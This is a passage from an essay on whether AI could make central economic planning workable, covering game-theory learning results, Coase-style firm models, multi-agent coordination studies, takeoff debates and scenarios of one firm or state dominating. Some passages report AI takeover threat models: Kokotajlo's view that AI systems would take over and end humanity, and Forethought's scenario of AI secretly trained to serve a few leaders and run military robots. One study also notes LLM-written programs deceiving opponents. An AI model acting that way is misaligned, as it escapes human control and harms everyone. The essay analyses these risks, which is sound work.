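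Leike and colleagues used this device to construct a set of strategies that includes everything an ordinary computer program could do. It also includes the best responses of agents who consider every strategy in the set possible. Such agents always assign some probability to the strategies the others are using, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

They still might not learn to act well when they don't know what game they are playing. In another version of matching pennies, one agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always plays heads. The second agent wins only a third of the time and could easily do better. But if it starts out strongly believing that any change of habit would bring permanent disaster, it will never experiment.

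Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. An agent picks one of its theories at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each theory is, and acts for a while as if that theory were true, so it tries things it would otherwise avoid. They proved that if all agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing almost the best response to the others approaches 100 per cent. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because agents who act on randomly chosen theories aren't perfectly rational in their sense.

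Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They proved that rational agents who know the game and start with suitable beliefs from this set will learn to play close to an equilibrium. They also constructed an agent that predicts its own future choices consistently.

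These results show that equals can predict one another in principle, but they don't provide a practical method. A reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to its answers, but nobody can tell when they are good enough. In an unknown game, the agents generally learn only about situations they have experienced. A planner often has to know how agents would respond to an untried plan, and it may not be able to learn this from years of accurate predictions under the old one.

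### Reading the other agent's code

AI agents could also predict each other by reading each other's programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called an equilibrium between such programs a program equilibrium. In the smelters' price game, each owner could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the price high. Otherwise undercut." If both submit it, neither gains by switching to another program, although both would undercut in a single ordinary round of the game. But the agreement is fragile, because any difference between the two programs' text, even a comma, would end it.

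Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it keeps the price high regardless of the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. If the other smelter uses the same program, the simulation contains another simulation, and so on, but each level has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain has 20 levels on average. The last level keeps the price high and every level above copies it, so both smelters always keep their prices high. Against a program that always undercuts, this one undercuts 95 per cent of the time.

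These agents avoid Morgenstern's endless chain because each gains by matching the other. When one agent gains from a match and the other loses, as with the inspector and the warehouses, publishing a program helps the opponent unless the program makes random choices the opponent can't foresee. A planner could therefore expect agents to publish their programs in some dealings and hide them in others. It would also need a way to check that an agent was running the program it had published.

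In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested language models in such games and measured how well the models could predict what a program would do. The models wrote programs to play against each other and could read their opponents' code before revising their own. Some of the programs cooperated, while others tried to maximise their own score or deceive their opponents. So letting agents read each other's code doesn't by itself make them cooperate or prevent deception.

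The code in these games was short enough to read. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what it will do, but an observer can study its past behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues compared this with asking the model about itself. They trained models to predict simple features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as an answer's second letter, and then trained other models to predict the same features from records of the first models' behaviour. Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly about 48 per cent of the time, while the more capable GPT-4o predicted it about 32 per cent of the time. The researchers had no such success with harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

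Both models are now out of date, but the comparison suggests that a more capable system doesn't necessarily predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicts itself. A planner might learn more by asking an agent what it would do than by studying the agent's past orders, if the agent had no reason to mislead it.

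## When is it more efficient to decide centrally?

A planner that owns every factory can give orders to the AI agents that run them, instead of predicting what they will do. Managers of large companies already work this way. When the British economist Ronald Coase toured American factories as a student in the early 1930s, many Western economists thought Lenin's plan to run the Russian economy as one big factory was impossible. Yet some Western factories were enormous, and their managers planned everything inside them. Coase wondered why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well, and why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone if managers do it better.

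Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has costs. A can factory that buys its lids has to find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate contracts. If it makes the lids itself, it avoids those costs but has more to manage, and managers make worse decisions as they take on more. A firm therefore grows until organising one more activity internally would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

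Suppose the factory would spend $70,000 a year on searching and negotiating if it bought lids, or $50,000 on managing production if it made them. If all other costs are the same, it should make the lids. An AI manager might reduce the $50,000 to $20,000, which would strengthen the case for making them. But Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make market research and price checks much cheaper too. If the agents reduce the $70,000 to $10,000, the factory should buy its lids. Because AI can lower both costs, we can't tell from Coase's theory alone whether firms will grow.

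Cosma Shalizi suggests a similar trade-off for whole economies in *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a note he calls "seriously underbaked". A planner has to gather an impossible amount of knowledge. But in the standard theory, markets are sure to reach an equilibrium only if people can trade every good for every possible circumstance, such as an umbrella for delivery on Tuesday if it rains. People would then have to follow a vast number of prices and pay the costs of trading in all those markets. Shalizi wonders whether reducing one burden must increase the other, but he hasn't worked out the theory.

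### A head office and two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the choice more precise with a model of a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café. It has three stages:

1. The three parties agree who will own the cafés.
2. Each decides how much effort to make. For example, a manager can learn what her neighbours like to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance.
3. They bargain over the earnings.

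Ownership matters because it affects what each party could do if the bargaining failed. A manager who owns her café can keep running it alone, but one who doesn't own it has nothing to work with.

The model divides the earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each of the three parties the average of what its arrival adds when they arrive in random order. In two of the six possible orders, a manager arrives last and completes the group. In one, she arrives just after the head office and forms a pair with it. In the other three, she arrives before the head office and can only work alone.

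Two numbers then determine how hard she works. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor that multiplies the value of her effort in a pair with the head office if the head office controls both cafés, perhaps because the cafés can share deliveries. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could get without the head office.

Suppose an afternoon spent learning local tastes is worth $60 when she and the head office run only her café. If α is 0.5, it is worth $30 when she works alone. She also gets a third of what her effort adds when all three cooperate, but that is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest of her reward is:

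If she owns her café: $60/6 + $30/2 = $25

If the head office owns both: $60λ/6 = $10λ

She therefore works harder under central ownership if λ is greater than 2.5. The general condition is λ > 1 + 3α. The head office always works harder when it owns both cafés, so above this threshold all three parties work harder. This raises total earnings because people who keep only part of what their effort produces tend to put in too little effort.

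This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If λ is 2, the manager puts in less effort under central ownership and the head office puts in more, so central ownership could still be better overall. A low λ therefore doesn't prove that the managers should own their cafés.

The model is also less about planning than it first appears, because the three parties eventually agree to run both cafés together, whoever owns them. Ownership changes how hard they work before they agree, but not whether they coordinate the deliveries.

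### Knowledge and attention

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig express Hayek's argument by adding knowledge that only a manager can hold and without which her ovens are useless. If the head office owns both cafés but only one manager works with it, the two of them can use only one café, so they gain nothing from coordination. The manager's reward for her afternoon falls to $10, compared with $25 if she owned the café, and the head office has no more reason to make an effort than before. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is.

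If AI turns that knowledge into data that the head office can own, the earlier condition applies again, and central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 2.5, possibly at lower values too.

The head office also needs the capacity to use what it knows. Suppose there are *N* similar managers and the head office can handle only *K* of their cafés. Central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

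With ten managers and α at 0.5, the threshold is about 3.2 if the head office can handle five cafés and about 1.6 if it can handle all ten. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* greatly. They cite an estimate that people can consciously process as little as 60 bits a second, whereas language models can read hundreds of pages at once and look up facts in enormous databases.

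But capacity matters only relative to the size of the task. If the head office can handle ten cafés and the chain grows to a hundred, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 15. An AI able to run a national chain might still have far too little capacity to run a national economy. The formula also assumes that λ is the same whether the head office coordinates two cafés or a hundred, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption.

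### Deals without the head office

In this model, managers can cooperate only through the head office, so two café owners can't agree to share a van or buy flour together. Suppose, as a simple extension that is not in the paper, that the two owners could achieve the same coordination gain by themselves, making the afternoon's work worth $30λ to the pair. Without the restriction, an owner's reward under the Shapley value rises to $20 + $5λ, while her reward as an employee is still $10λ. With α at 0.5, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 4.

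The restriction may have been reasonable when such deals took a lot of time. But AI agents could find a partner, agree terms and check deliveries very cheaply, so leaving these deals out is a serious weakness in a model of AI's effects.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also argue that a centre needs fewer connections. If ten units each send messages to all the others, there are 90 links, but a centre needs only ten. This is a good argument against a committee in which everyone consults everyone else, but a much weaker one against a market, because a tin manufacturer can respond to a price without contacting every other user of tin.

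### Have decisions already moved to the centre?

American retailing provides most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence. Besides describing how Mrs Fields and Walmart moved decisions to head office, they report that:

- The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent.
- Retailers with fewer than 100 employees made more than half of retail sales in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017.
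- Across the private sector, the share of an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown, mainly in sales rather than staff. This fits the model, since such a firm can manage more business without adding many people. But the firms may buy more computers because they are successful and can afford them, and large retailers may have grown for other reasons, such as bulk buying and mergers.

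Market share is also an imperfect measure of how centrally decisions are made. A chain can have large sales and still let each store manager choose what to stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that chains' expansion into new areas explains most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990. When a chain opens a shop in a new town, its national share rises, but shoppers in that town may have one more shop to choose from.

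Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. The figures show that large firms can thrive alongside better information technology, but four large retailers competing for customers are still very different from a single planner.

### Knowledge can move outwards too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well decentralise decisions. He points out that a franchise's head office has a lot of tacit knowledge of its own, for example about marketing and supply chains. Many local decisions already follow a written manual. If AI can learn what head office knows, a restaurant owner might forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and stop paying for the franchise.

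Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move in this direction, but still expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot. Goldfarb replies that coordination doesn't require one owner. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still decide what to sell. But these sellers aren't fully independent, because the platforms set the fees and can change how easily customers find each seller.

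AI might also let one person do the work of a team. Goldfarb cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He doesn't expect large firms to keep this advantage to themselves, because AI spreads quickly. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. But a restaurant owner with a subscription can't use as much AI as a chain that can run thousands of agents all day. Wide access will protect small firms only if extra computing power gives large ones little advantage.

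The two sides disagree about what Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee would mean. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention it as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb says it could equally be "radical decentralization". Both could be right, because one person would make or delegate every decision inside the company, but an economy with a hundred thousand such companies would have many independent owners.

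### From a firm to an economy

In a footnote, Goldfarb also doubts "the leap" from this model to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he leaves the question to others. He has good reasons for doubt. A café chain can learn from the market what flour costs, what other employers pay, and whether customers prefer a rival's coffee. In 1962 the Austrian School economist Murray Rothbard argued that a firm which absorbed all its suppliers and competitors would lose these outside prices and have the same problem as a socialist planner. Shadow prices could replace some outside prices, but a gain from coordinating two cafés is no evidence that shadow prices could replace them all.

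The model also includes only the earnings of the head office and managers. If they run the only two cafés in town, common ownership lets them raise the price of coffee. They would regard the extra profit as a gain from coordination, but it would come from their customers. Independent firms might therefore serve an economy better even where a merger would increase their earnings.

The model assumes that the parties choose the owners together, so even if central ownership were more efficient for everyone, they would still have to agree to it. But a company with a large technical lead, or a government using force, could impose central control whether or not it was efficient.

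### Who deals with the hard cases?

Firms can also centralise only the difficult decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a model in which workers try to solve problems and ask a more knowledgeable "solver" when they can't. Suppose each worker tries one problem a day and can solve 60 per cent of them, and the solver takes half a day to answer a question. Five workers then ask two questions a day on average, which takes up all of the solver's time. If workers can solve 80 per cent, one solver can support ten of them.

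Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that can do either job. The agents all have the same knowledge, and there are so many of them that human time becomes the bottleneck. Whether people end up with more or fewer of the hard decisions depends on how much the AI knows. Basic AI, which knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, takes over routine work and pushes some people up into solving harder problems. Advanced AI, which knows as much as someone who was a solver before AI, answers workers' questions and pushes some human solvers down into routine work.

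AI can also shrink or enlarge the team under the best human solver. In one of the paper's examples, the formulas give her about eight and a half workers before AI arrives. She can support only about three and a half basic AI agents, which solve 42.5 per cent of problems, because they ask more questions than her former team did. She can support about thirteen advanced agents, which solve 85 per cent.

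These firms never merge into one, because each solver's time is limited. But Ide and Talamàs expect competition to direct computing power to the best AI model available, so the firms all use the same one. In this economy, a single AI model could make millions of decisions for separate owners without anyone drawing up a central plan.

### Could AI remove the limit on firm size?

Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind take up Coase's question about the giant firm. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), they separate an agent's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. In their main example, a firm with *m* workers, who may be people or AI agents, produces this much per worker:

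*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

Here *L* measures the workers' competence and *y* their ability to coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term falls as the firm grows, as long as *y* is below 1, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand over work. Output per worker is highest when

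*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

If *y* is 0.75, the best size is six workers. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so if workers become ten times better at their jobs, they produce ten times as much but the best size doesn't change.

If *y* is greater than 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues think AI might eventually cross this threshold because copies of one model can share all their information about a task, unchanged, and work toward a common goal. Human colleagues forget things, misunderstand each other and have their own career interests. Once AI crosses the threshold, one giant AI firm supplies almost all of a large enough market, though small firms with human workers can survive in niche markets.

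Firms won't necessarily grow steadily as AI improves. At first they may shrink, because one manager with a few AI agents can do what used to take a department. Once AI crosses the threshold, the largest firm suddenly becomes enormous. Further improvements can then reduce the number of agents it needs, because demand for its product is limited. This doesn't make decisions less centralised, because the firm can still supply the whole market with fewer agents.

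Employment can also change suddenly. In one example, Imas and colleagues hold AI's task skills fixed and slowly improve its coordination. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until *y* reaches about 0.85, when firms staffed only by AI become cheaper and the specialists all lose their jobs at once. A small improvement in coordination could therefore affect employment more than a large improvement in task skills.

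Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity to prevent a "firm singularity" in practice. Their model also assumes that a rival can always offer to reorganise the industry if nobody would be worse off, which helps prevent a giant firm from exploiting its position. In practice, a rival would first need chips, money and customers. The model describes only one industry at a time. A firm that made all the world's cans would still have to buy tin from a mine, so even a giant firm in every industry would not amount to central planning unless those firms merged.

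The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered that possibility in his 2025 essay on fully automated firms. The AI chief executive of such a firm could follow every project closely, while a human one has to delegate almost everything. Patel asked why such a firm would pay another company's profit margin when it could copy the skills it needed. He used Coase's theory to argue that firms would grow, but he thought that planning inside a firm needs the discipline of an outside market. If he is right, a firm that absorbed all its competitors would lose a check that had helped it succeed.

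A firm also can't copy everything. Adding more AI engineers won't give the can factory a tin mine or permission to dig one, so trading with a company that has them might still be cheaper.

### Do AI agents work well together?

Today's AI agents are much worse at coordinating than these scenarios require. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the system and the task. Agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work, or failed to check the results.

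Yubin Kim and colleagues found, also in 2025, that whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended on the task. On planning tasks where each step relies on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. On financial analysis that agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80 per cent better. The coordinator also limited the spread of errors, which multiplied about four times in coordinated teams and about 17 times when agents worked independently.

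Imas and colleagues also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. That probably understates the value of adding agents, because a team can also finish sooner. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Patel in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs, and that single agents working for longer accounted for more.

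Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the success of single agents as a reason to expect centralisation. That reasoning holds for a firm choosing between one agent and five for the same job, but no single agent could run an economy at today's speeds. An AI planner would need a vast number of agents working together, so coordination failures would hurt it too, possibly more than they would hurt a market. In a market, the can factory's agent and the mine's agent only have to agree on a price and a delivery, without sharing a plan or understanding each other's work.

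These results could also become outdated quickly. Most of the systems in the 2025 studies are already old, and developers can train agents specifically to work in teams.

### Would one owner still decentralise?

Even in an economy run entirely by AI, there would be some reasons to leave decisions to local systems. The first reason Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give is signal delay. A trading program next to a stock exchange can react before a distant one receives the news, and a Mars rover would lose several minutes at every rock if it had to wait for instructions from Earth.

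On Earth, signal delay limits central planning very little. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world through optical fibre, and few orders for tin need a faster response. Delay is a reason to let a local system act on its own, but not a reason to give it a separate owner. A Mars rover, for example, steers around rocks by itself, while people on Earth still decide where it should go.

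Unforeseen events are a better reason to leave some decisions to local agents. No contract or plan can list everything that might go wrong, and AI agents may create new surprises for one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that local agents may therefore need the right to decide what to do in situations the plan doesn't cover. They also expect local decision-making to do well in turbulent times, so centralisation might not increase steadily even if AI eventually leads to more of it.

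But in their model, the case for separate ownership is weaker once the managers are AIs. The café manager needed to own her café because she would otherwise put less effort into it. An AI copy that works just as hard without owning anything doesn't need this incentive. If all the copies reliably worked this hard, even a small coordination gain could justify central ownership. But if each copy favoured its own café, as a human manager might, the incentive problem would return.

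The owner of a single system might also use prices inside it. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a shared computer at Harvard. Users received allowances of an artificial currency, with more going to more important projects, and bid for the hours they wanted, much as food banks later bid for truckloads of food.

In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler extended the idea to the programs themselves, proposing "agoric" computing, named after the Greek word for marketplace. Programs would buy processor time and storage, and sell their services to one another. For example, a delivery planner could choose between two route-finding programs by comparing their prices and the quality of their routes, without any information about how they work. Miller and Drexler drew directly on Hayek. If memory became scarce, its price would rise and programs would use less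 of it, as happens with tin in his example.

A company that owned a million AI agents might organise them this way because it was cheaper than supervising each one. From outside, the company would look like one decision-maker, though most of its decisions would come from trades between its agents. It could still change the budgets, cancel a trade or switch an agent off, but doing so often would make the prices less useful.

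## Could one AI system come to control the whole economy?

Someone has to gain control of a million AI agents before choosing whether to give them orders or let them trade. Efficiency may have little to do with who succeeds. The Soviet Communist Party could impose central planning because it already held power, and it didn't have to outcompete markets first. One AI system could come to plan the economy in the same way, if whoever controlled it became too powerful to stop.

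In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. It might be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any person.

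A singleton could plan the world's economy, but it might choose not to. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine might enforce a few background rules while people hardly noticed it, and the can factory would still buy its tin from the mine. A planner doesn't have to be a singleton either, since the Soviet Union planned its economy for about sixty years while competing with other states.

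Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He cites the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. But the number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945, so the trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form.

### One developer pulls ahead

An AI that can do AI research can help build a better AI, which can then do the research faster. The first developer to reach this point might leave everyone else behind. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008 and on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records both exchanges. "Foom" is a nickname for explosively fast self-improvement.

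Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought AI would transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or be spread among many. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventors built on each other's work over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a very fast change soon after researchers built human-like AI.

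The collected debate by Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, and asks investors for money to keep doing this in secret until it can take over the world. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical, because a real company depends on tools that other people make, and others copy its best ideas. He compared UberTool with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who tried in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his own team build better ones. The tools were excellent, but Xerox and Apple took up the ideas, and Engelbart's laboratory never became dominant.

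Yudkowsky preferred examples from biology. The first molecule that could copy itself had no competitors, and its descendants filled the planet. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, yet humans run the world. He thought a better way of thinking would improve everything an AI did at once, and that rivals couldn't buy it piece by piece.

A small lead in time can become a large lead in ability if progress speeds up. Suppose that an AI's ability takes eight months to double, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows exactly the same path four months later:

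| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability | Rival's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 14 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 15½ | 32 | 3.7 |

The rival is always four months behind, but within three and a half months the leader goes from being twice as able as the rival to nearly nine times as able. The time each doubling takes can't keep shrinking forever. Once the leader's progress slows, the rival will catch up four months later, unless the leader has used those months to stop it. Bostrom expects an agency with a decisive lead could do this.

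This route works only if each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The research must also not stall while the AI waits for experiments or more chips, and the leader must keep its methods secret and be willing to act against its rivals. Hanson mainly objects to the assumption of secrecy, because a developer that sells its AI reveals a good deal about it, and one that sells nothing has to find another way to pay for its computers.

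The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo holds a view closer to Yudkowsky's. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with him, reports his view that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence will gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. He expects that, by default, the AI systems will take over and humanity will die out, because the systems could pursue their goals better without people. An AI that took over in this way would have no human consumers whose wants it needed to learn, so it could plan the economy without facing much of Hayek's knowledge problem. But Kokotajlo also describes a world with a handful of such systems, which might still have to trade with or fight each other.

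### How large are the leads now?

So far, no one has kept the lead for long. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes at the top of its index of AI capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the leading ones. These figures fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's, but they don't refute Yudkowsky, because he was predicting what would happen once AI could do most of the research itself. In the example above, a four-month lead was small at first but became very large later.

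Comparisons between released models may also miss a lead inside a laboratory. A company might withhold its best model because it is dangerous, or because it is more valuable for doing research than as a product. Withholding it also makes the lead last longer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that when a developer sells access to an AI, other countries can train their own models on its outputs. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on a question, made it much easier for others to build something similar. But rivals may have unreleased models too, so the hidden gap could be smaller than the public one.

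A developer that wanted to get far ahead of its rivals would also need chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the ones that AI developers buy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive more than half of the world's spending on rented computing. Some leading AI developers rent computers from a company that sells a competing model.

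This concentration makes a single planner easier to imagine, because a government that controlled one of these bottlenecks could hold back every developer it disliked. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips. But the concentration is also an obstacle to a single planner, because no company or country owns the whole chain. An AI that had become ten times better at research would still need chips from factories in Taiwan, and those factories would still need machines from the Netherlands.

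### One country outgrows the rest

A country could also come to dominate through growth, without attacking anybody. Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the fact that output has doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. But if AI and robots do the work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, who then produce more output. The growth rate itself could then keep rising. Forethought concedes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth so much. It illustrates the idea with this formula:

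*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose that one bloc of countries produces 60 per cent of the world's output and initially grows at 3 per cent a year, while the other produces 40 per cent and grows at 2 per cent. If they neither trade nor copy each other, the larger bloc's share rises to 69 per cent after 20 years, 86 per cent after 30 and 98 per cent after 33. The formula gives infinite output soon after that, so growth would have to slow down before then.

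Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it tried to grow without trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to start with, which the United States and its allies together already have. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70 per cent. The eightfold rise would have to be in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25 per cent share can't rise eightfold. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent.

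No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt. In Forethought's example, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, so each country's share of world output stays the same. If economies were doubling every few weeks, they would soon make up the loss. A country that could survive without trade might not need to cut it off, because it could demand better terms by threatening to.

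Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt existing methods, and AI may spread even more easily. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell them advice. They might show a German factory how to build better robots with its existing machines, and those robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban its own companies from making very profitable sales.

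Copying might become harder if AI replaced the staff who now leak secrets. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argues that a company run by AIs would contain no human who knew the important secrets or could be a spy. The reader thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world, if it had a lead of years, or maybe months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument covers only secrets inside the laboratory, since a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart to copy it.

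A bloc that outgrew the rest might not stay together. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could prevent a split.

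A leading country might also secure its position by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their output, a country with 60 per cent of output would keep the same share. But a country that temporarily had 90 per cent could make that share permanent before the others caught up.

None of this would necessarily put one decision-maker in charge. The United States could produce 99 per cent of the world's output and still have millions of owners who trade with each other. But it could lead to planning indirectly, because a country that wanted to outgrow the world would have to control what its companies sold and to whom. By the time it succeeded, it might already have given up much of its free market.

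### One company outgrows the rest

A company with a single owner would come closer to a central planner. Forethought thinks it is unlikely, though more plausible than it sounds, that one company could outgrow the rest of the world's economy. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and robots, before it lost that monopoly.

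An AI company couldn't simply buy the world's productive capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. Even spending $1 trillion a year would hardly make a difference. But if the company started with $1 trillion of robots that built more robots, and their number doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion of robots after nine months. If they doubled once a year, it would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and other companies would probably have equally good AI long before then. Forethought first estimated that capital would double about once a year after AI reached human level. It has since added that the relevant AI would be much more capable by then, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

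The company would also have to do all this without the government stepping in. Governments would have a strong reason to step in, since a company with that many factories could make weapons. To prevent this, the company might lobby, fight in court, or make the government too dependent on its services to risk a confrontation.

### A state imposes a plan

A government could plan its own economy without outgrowing anyone, by taking over the country's AI systems and ordering firms to follow the systems' instructions. According to Forethought's listener, MacAskill had an autocracy in mind when he said that superintelligence could coordinate an economy more easily if all the AIs had the same boss.

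A ruler who wanted this would still have to make people obey, and in the past that took a lot of other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. It describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check:

- A head of state or company boss replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
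- The leaders of an AI project secretly train their systems to serve them. Those systems then train the next ones in the same way, until some of them are running military robots.
- A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers or plan their campaign.

A coup may not require control of a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stayed out of it. Once in power, the new rulers could use AI workers to break strikes and could even replace the supporters who had helped them. This scenario assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought wrote, and institutions careless enough to let it run the army.

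A ruler can seize power without planning the economy, though. After his coup in Chile, Pinochet sold state companies and freed most prices. China's government still writes five-year plans, but most goods there sell at market prices. A dictator who mainly wants wealth and obedience may find it easier to tax markets than to replace them.

A state that planned badly would also fall behind countries that didn't. This happened to the Soviet Union, and it is probably the main obstacle to planning in one country. But a wasteful planner can sometimes still get ahead of its rivals. Forethought's podcast discusses whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in building a robot economy, which could let them achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to build advanced AI. One possible reason is that they can force people to consume less.

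Suppose a market economy and a planned one begin with the same number of robots. In the market economy, people use 40 per cent of what the robots make to build more robots, so the stock grows by 40 per cent a year. The planner wastes a fifth of what its robots could make but uses 80 per cent of the rest to build more, so its stock grows by 64 per cent a year. After five years, the planned economy has more than twice as many robots, though its people consume much less. Hungry workers and strikes would limit such a policy in an economy that depended on human labour, but not in one that depended on robots.

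The planner in this example doesn't need to be good at finding out what people want, because an autocrat may mostly want robots and weapons.

### What can competition law do?

Competition law works best against mergers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention merger control and forced separation of businesses as rules that can limit centralisation even where it would be efficient. In 2022, for example, Nvidia abandoned its plan to buy the chip designer Arm after the American competition authority sued to stop it. Small purchases are harder to police, because each may look harmless even if together they put an industry under one owner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that deals in which a private-equity firm adds another business to one it already owns rose from 43 per cent of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 per cent in 2020.

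The US Supreme Court held in 1966 that a company may lawfully become a monopoly by growing on its own, if that growth comes from a better product, business skill or luck. An AI developer that pulled ahead by improving its own AI would have a better product, so a regulator could act only if the company then used unfair methods to keep its position.

Courts are also slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025 that included sharing some of its data with competitors. A lead that doubled in months could become decisive long before such a case ended. Competition law also does little to stop a government that wants a monopoly for itself.

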